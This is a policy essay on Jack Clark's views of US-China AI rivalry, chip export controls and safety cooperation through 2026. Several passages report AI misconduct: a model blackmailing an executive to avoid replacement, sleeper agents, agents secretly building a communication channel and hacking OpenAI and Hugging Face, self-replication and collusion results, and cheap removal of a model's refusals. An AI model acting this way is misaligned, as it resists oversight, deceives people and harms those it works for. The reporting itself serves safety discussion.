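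Clark has reported some of the evidence for this view himself. In *Import AI 454* (April 2026), he described HiFloat4, a Huawei format that stores each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, using a quarter of the memory. Huawei's researchers trained three models of up to 30 billion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training error was about 1.0% higher with HiFloat4 than with 16 bits, and about 1.5% higher with MXFP4, a rival format developed in the West. Clark thought the export controls might be one reason for the work, since a shortage of Nvidia chips makes it more valuable to get the most out of Huawei's. He was right to be tentative, because companies with plenty of chips want the same savings, which is why MXFP4 exists.

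In November, Clark covered AscendGYM in *Import AI 482*. This Chinese benchmark tests how well AI agents can speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations. Clark wrote that the benchmark could help to "close the gap with Western alternatives". Anthropic's Opus 5 performed best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. American AI may therefore help Huawei make up for the lack of American chips.

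Savings like these multiply the compute a laboratory already has, so they help most where there are many good chips. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* said that chip quality times quantity is what counts. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still trailed Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

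Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make have risen. According to Brussels Report, US officials thought in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but later concluded that it could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. They also found that a Huawei system with 384 of these chips performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72 of Nvidia's best, or about five Huawei chips for each Nvidia one. At that rate, three million 910Cs would match fewer than 600,000 Nvidia chips, shared among all of China's AI companies, while Amodei thought a single decisive system might need millions.

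The rules on chipmaking equipment also limit how much Huawei can gain from the ban on chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that the rules deny China's factories the most advanced tools for making both processors and the fast memory that AI chips need. In the minutes of the investor meeting, DeepSeek rated Huawei's latest system as comparable to Nvidia's and named production capacity as the main constraint.

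Supporters and critics of the controls both cite DeepSeek's V4 as evidence. It runs on Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's, which critics take as proof that the controls have failed. But DeepSeek told customers that the price of the larger version would fall significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*. The Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, judged that DeepSeek lacked the compute to offer V4 at scale. *Weekly* also mentions a US government claim that DeepSeek had used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips in training. V4 shows that Huawei's chips can run a strong model, but not that China has enough of them or that DeepSeek could have trained the model without Nvidia.

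### Chips and data

In January 2025, Clark wrote that R1's 800,000 samples made the existing forms of control "moot" because reasoning could now spread as text. That claim is in tension with his request for stricter chip rules five months later.

The two views are consistent if the aim is to stay ahead, since a distilled model does not surpass the model it learned from. Amodei also pointed out that AI companies own many more chips than they use to train their best-known models, because they need the rest for experiments and failed attempts. A model that is cheap to copy can still be expensive to run for millions of people, as DeepSeek found with V4. Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point", a short period in which several companies could make good reasoning models because the method was new and still cheap. He expected this to end as spending rose.

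That prediction has held up only in part, since the best Chinese models have stayed about eight months behind. When Anthropic complained about distillation in July 2026, it also called for tighter chip controls, Seth reported. That month, *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (*China Tech News*, 2026) reported that Amodei accepted open models but opposed chip sales to China.

Chip controls do much less for Clark's other aim, limiting proliferation. A person who wants help with a weapon needs only a copy of a capable open-weight model and enough hardware to run it. Clark reported in April 2026 that a safety tester with less than $500 of compute had cut the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, from 100% to 5% on a standard set of harmful requests. Controls may delay the first Chinese model with a dangerous ability, but they can't recall it after it is released.

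### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, and Nvidia told investors it would take a $5.5 billion charge (Kahn, 2025, *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*). Within months the government allowed the sales for a 15% fee, a reversal ChinaTalk discussed in *EMERGENCY POD*. In September, Clark told the committee he was "very concerned" by this decision.

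In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the chip six times better than the best one then available to China. From January 2026 officials reviewed applications one by one. Brookings lists the conditions: exports could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, sellers had to check their buyers to prevent military use, and the government took 25% of the price.

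Amodei led Anthropic's public opposition. He called the decision a "major mistake", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Clark's remarks in Import AI were less direct, and from March another team at the company was responsible for export controls. In April he wrote that China was "being starved of frontier compute", and in November that the controls were forcing Chinese organisations to use Huawei's chips.

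By April, Beijing was also limiting China's access to US chips. Washington required Nvidia's H200s to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for operations abroad, so Nvidia had sold none, according to the newsletter AI Central. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

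This is also a problem for Sacks's argument. The United States offered China a much better chip than the H20, and Beijing turned away most of the supply to protect its own industry. Beijing also reportedly plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on computing infrastructure, with 80% sourced domestically, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). The earlier controls may have helped convince Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, but renewed sales did not change its mind.

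Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. That same week, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a remaining loophole that lets Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. Tang reported that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users, and that chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licenses. The loophole may have been large. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claimed that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and quoted an export lawyer who thought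 the training might have happened abroad.

As of early December 2026, American policy has moved back towards what Clark asked for, after a year in which Beijing did much of the restricting of chip sales to China. Several large Chinese internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That is about thirty times the stock DeepSeek reportedly had in July.

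## Can Clark's race argument be squared with cooperation on safety?

Clark's race argument can in principle be squared with cooperation on safety, because a country can withhold chips from a rival and still negotiate with it about particular dangers. It is harder to say whether his view of China allows for such talks. In June 2025 he told Congress that the United States could manage the risk of AI accidents at home but not in China. About a month later, he told his readers that Chinese scientists were studying almost exactly the same risks as American companies.

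### The blackmail test

Clark's main example of an accident came from his own company. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave Claude emails implying that the fictional company would soon replace Claude with another AI system, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to try to preserve itself. Clark told the committee that this was an extreme experiment and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. He added that models from every major laboratory did similar things when tested.

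Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the hearing, Clark said no, because companies publish this research. Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before a hidden behaviour appears. Clark thought testing for them would take about a month. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He had some reason for doubt, since Clark cited Anthropic's own work on sleeper agents in his written testimony as a sign that some risks are hard to test for. Mowshowitz thought Clark should not have tried to reassure Dunn.

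When Clark says that "we" can't manage such risks in China, he probably means that Americans have no authority over Chinese laboratories. That is true, but it does not show that Chinese developers manage the risks worse than American ones do. If models from every major laboratory resort to blackmail, the developer's nationality is not the cause.

Events in 2026 also weakened the claim that Americans can manage the problem at home. In *Import AI 471*, Clark described how hundreds of AI agents had secretly built a communication system on OpenAI's infrastructure, then hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot".

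### The Shanghai study

In *Import AI 422* (28 July 2025), Clark summarised a safety study of about 100 pages by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute. The researchers tested about 20 models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States.

| Danger | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Nine scenarios based on real software flaws and two on getting past firewalls | Good at simple attacks, but no model completed an attack from start to finish |
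| Biological weapons | Hazardous knowledge, and finding errors in laboratory protocols | Leading models beat human experts at both |
| Chemical weapons | Hazardous knowledge, and openly harmful requests | Leading models beat human experts, and most models complied with the requests |
| Persuasion | An experiment with about 9,000 people | More capable models posed a greater risk |
| Deceiving developers | Situations that gave models a reason to fake good behaviour | Most models did not |
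| Self-replication | Whether an agent would copy itself to other machines without supervision | Some powerful models seldom did; Alibaba's Qwen models posed the greatest risk |
| Collusion | Agents that could commit fraud together in a simulated society | A small amount, most of it by DeepSeek's R1-0528 |

Clark found "almost a 1:1 overlap" between these risks and the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover in the reports they publish with new models. He called this reassuring, given the tensions between the two countries. He was less impressed by two further experiments. He thought the one on lying under pressure mostly measured flattery, and the one on deliberately underperforming in tests mostly measured how well models follow instructions.

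Some of the overlap exists because the researchers took their deception experiment from Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American safety group, and some of their biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, an American test. The study is therefore weak evidence that the two countries arrived at the same worries independently. But shared tests are useful for cooperation, because two governments that wanted to limit a dangerous ability would first need to agree on how to measure it. It is also a good sign that a Chinese state-backed laboratory was willing to report that Chinese models did worst on self-replication and collusion.

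### What Beijing requires

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, replied to Clark's headline that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville pointed to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025 and brought into force that November. The standards list 31 risks that developers must guard against. Some of these match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They can't legally launch a model in China until it passes these standards.

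Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that no such process existed.

Colville is right about the law, but he and Clark disagree less than his reply suggests. Clark had noted in the same article that many Chinese companies test whether their models follow party doctrine, and he found it notable that the Shanghai study included no such tests. He had also told Congress a month earlier that making models conform to doctrine was the main intervention Anthropic could see in Chinese systems.

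The Shanghai study shows what some Chinese scientists choose to measure, while the standards show what the state makes companies do. The same people can be involved in both. Colville notes that two contributors to the standards had also co-written a paper on international AI safety. A scientist in Shanghai can agree with Anthropic about self-replicating AI but still have no power to commit Beijing to anything. Such agreement gives negotiators a common vocabulary, but they can't infer from it what either government would accept. Colville thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks.

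His article also casts doubt on Clark's later statement, in September 2025 answers to the committee, that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to the basics of responsible development. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed a safety pledge in December 2024 that proposed a system for testing models. Clark did not mention the pledge. He may have thought it too weak to count, especially as DeepSeek had published no testing policy of its own.

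### Is authoritarian AI inescapable?

In April 2026, Clark returned to Chinese models in *Import AI 454*, where he discussed a study of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The researchers were independent of Moonshot and came from several universities and research groups, including the fellowship programme of Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor. They compared K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

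K2.5 was about as capable as the two American models in areas with both civilian and military uses, but refused far fewer weapons-related requests. The largest difference was in alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users should want. In an automated audit, K2.5 did substantially worse than the American models on misaligned behaviour, flattery and cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Clark saw "a very real east-west divide" here.

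He also noticed that K2.5 had less severe safety problems than DeepSeek V3.2, and thought this supported the idea that less intelligent models are less safe. But two Chinese models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the Shanghai researchers had found that reasoning models were more capable and less safe.

K2.5 refused questions about sensitive Chinese politics more often than the American models but less often than DeepSeek V3.2. Clark warned that he had seen no matching test on sensitive Western topics, so he could not tell whether the researchers had measured repression or just familiarity with a culture.

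Clark told Congress that AI built in an authoritarian country will be "inescapably" authoritarian. These results fit a weaker version of that claim. Both Chinese models avoided Chinese politics more than the American ones did, but the two differed in how much they avoided it, despite being built under the same government, so the developer's choices matter too. The alignment gap is a separate matter. A model that flatters its users or helps them cause harm is badly trained, but that doesn't make it authoritarian, and its developer could fix much of this with more safety work.

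*Import AI 422* contained further evidence against the idea that AI systems simply reflect the societies that build them. Researchers at Facebook compared 21 models with the views of 15,000 people in five countries. All the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and Alibaba's Qwen had much the same bias as its American and French competitors. Much of a model's outlook seems to come from training data and methods that developers everywhere share, although a state can add censorship.

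### Chips as a bargaining position

Clark came closest to connecting his two positions in his written answers. At the hearing, Representative Seth Moulton had called for an international agreement on military AI, along the lines of the Geneva Conventions. He later asked Clark in writing which norms should be non-negotiable and how the United States could establish them. Clark wanted a human involved in high-risk decisions, and wrote that export controls preserve America's technological advantage and its "bargaining position in establishing international norms". He also intended the enforcement money he asked for to help verify future agreements.

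Clark's race argument could be squared with cooperation on safety in two ways. First, a lead lets the United States slow down. If Chinese models are about eight months behind, American developers could pause for some months without being overtaken, but a longer pause would need China's agreement. Second, governments can track chips more easily than algorithms or model weights, so an agency that already tracks chips would be better prepared to check whether another country was keeping to a limit. The same difference matters in a research agenda for controlling the pace of AI, which Clark covered in *Import AI 473* in September 2026.

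However, a bargaining position is useful only if the United States is prepared to bargain, and Clark did not say what China should agree to or whether the United States would relax the controls in return. His other two suggestions to Moulton were that American security agencies adopt AI faster and that CAISI get permanent legal authority, so none of the three involved talking to China. The chips may also be worth less as a concession than he assumed, since China turned away most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell in 2026.

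Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified beside Clark, was more explicit and described two races. One is the contest for economic and military advantage, in which he wanted the United States to protect its technology and promote it abroad. The other is the race to build superintelligence, which any country could lose by losing control of what it builds. For the second, he proposed a narrow dialogue with China about reducing certain risks and verifying that both sides had done so, while competition continued in everything else.

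The Biden administration set a precedent for combining export controls with cooperation on safety. It imposed the first chip controls in 2022, when Jake Sullivan was national security adviser. Two years later, with the controls still in place, Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argued that the two countries should engage each other on grave risks even as they compete. The nuclear statement shows that controls and agreements can coexist, but it required little sacrifice from either side, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept a limit that hurt its interests.

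Open-weight models would be an obvious subject for such talks. In *Import AI 473*, Clark also covered a survey in which the startup 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed. Chinese models made up 38% of those it found, and 55% of the new ones in the second quarter of 2025. American law can't make Moonshot or Alibaba build safeguards that are harder to remove.

### From seat belts to brakes

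Clark's public position on speed changed between 2025 and 2026. At the hearing he told Representative Dusty Johnson that he saw no trade-off so far between safety and speed. He said that people buy cars because they trust the airbags and seat belts, and that American companies could win AI customers the same way. When another member asked about Anthropic's possible conflicts of interest, he said the company's goal was to win the race and make technology people could rely on.

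By June 2026, Clark wanted society to be able to slow AI down through government policy, according to The News International's *Anthropic's Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026). That summer, about 1,300 employees of the leading Western laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also signed.

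In *Import AI 467*, Clark called this a giant collective action problem. Every company and country might be better off if all of them slowed down, but any that slows down alone loses ground. He thought some levels of machine intelligence might, for now, be too dangerous to reach. In his October lecture to the IMF, he said humanity would have to develop the technology "slowly and deliberately" and show restraint.

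This makes China's cooperation more important to his argument than it was in 2025. A country that wants to slow down for longer than its lead lasts has to persuade its rival to slow down too, which it wouldn't need to do if it only wanted to win.

Clark discussed the government's choices in *Import AI 473*, where he summarised a paper by RAND, an American research institute. RAND sets out seven strategies in three groups:

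- **Coexistence.** The United States could dominate AI and suppress rivals, develop it jointly with a consortium that includes China, or prepare for it through voluntary commitments and informal coordination.
- **Denial.** It could seek a verified global halt above certain thresholds, stop its own frontier work and prevent foreign programmes by force if necessary, or, if all else fails, build protected settlements where some people could survive.
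- **Acceleration.** It could rely on markets and competition to make AI safe along the way.

RAND doesn't recommend any of these yet, because the right choice depends on facts that nobody knows, such as how close the danger is and whether countries can restrain themselves. It recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, including on technology to verify agreements.

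Clark thought the country was mostly following the acceleration strategy. He compared it to spending everything on a car's engine and "nothing on proactive safety measures like seatbelts or headlights or brakes". "Nothing" is an exaggeration, because the government pays for CAISI's tests. In 2025 he had compared safety measures to seat belts, which helped to sell cars, but by 2026 he also wanted brakes.

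Clark did not choose among RAND's strategies. His 2025 testimony is closest to dominance, while the pacing he has written about would require something more like a verified limit. Chip controls and verification technology could keep both options open for a while. The two strategies would conflict if the effort to dominate convinced Beijing that any proposed limit was a trick to keep China behind.

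### The 2026 talks

Critics made much the same complaint about Anthropic in September 2026, after Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In it, he argued for slower development and for working with China to gain time, but also called China a grave danger. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warning as "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war.

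A policy adviser made the argument in more detail in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being described this way. The adviser also cited a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, but acknowledged that the study did not cover political leaders.

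These critics were writing about Amodei, but Clark had used similar language before Congress. Mowshowitz criticised the rhetoric of that hearing, calling Clark's contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI a shibboleth, something a witness now has to say to be heard. He also objected to treating speed as the answer to a rival that copies you. If China follows quickly, each American acceleration also speeds up China, and the United States has to accelerate again.

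So far, the two governments have kept talking despite the talk of a race. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses, which gives even someone committed to the race a reason to attend. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

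That summit took place in Washington within two weeks of the row over Amodei's essay. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States then announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, but a company's chief executive does not speak for a government, and hostile language from a president might do more damage.

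Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

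In issues 474 to 480 of Import AI, published in the weeks after the Washington summit, Clark did not comment on the dialogue. In issue 482, from late November, he wrote about Huawei's chips but not about Shenzhen. Still, the agreement Bessent described is close to the norm Clark had proposed to Moulton a year earlier. If both governments use it, the incident channel would also let American officials learn of an accident in a Chinese laboratory, the kind of danger Clark had told Congress they could not manage.
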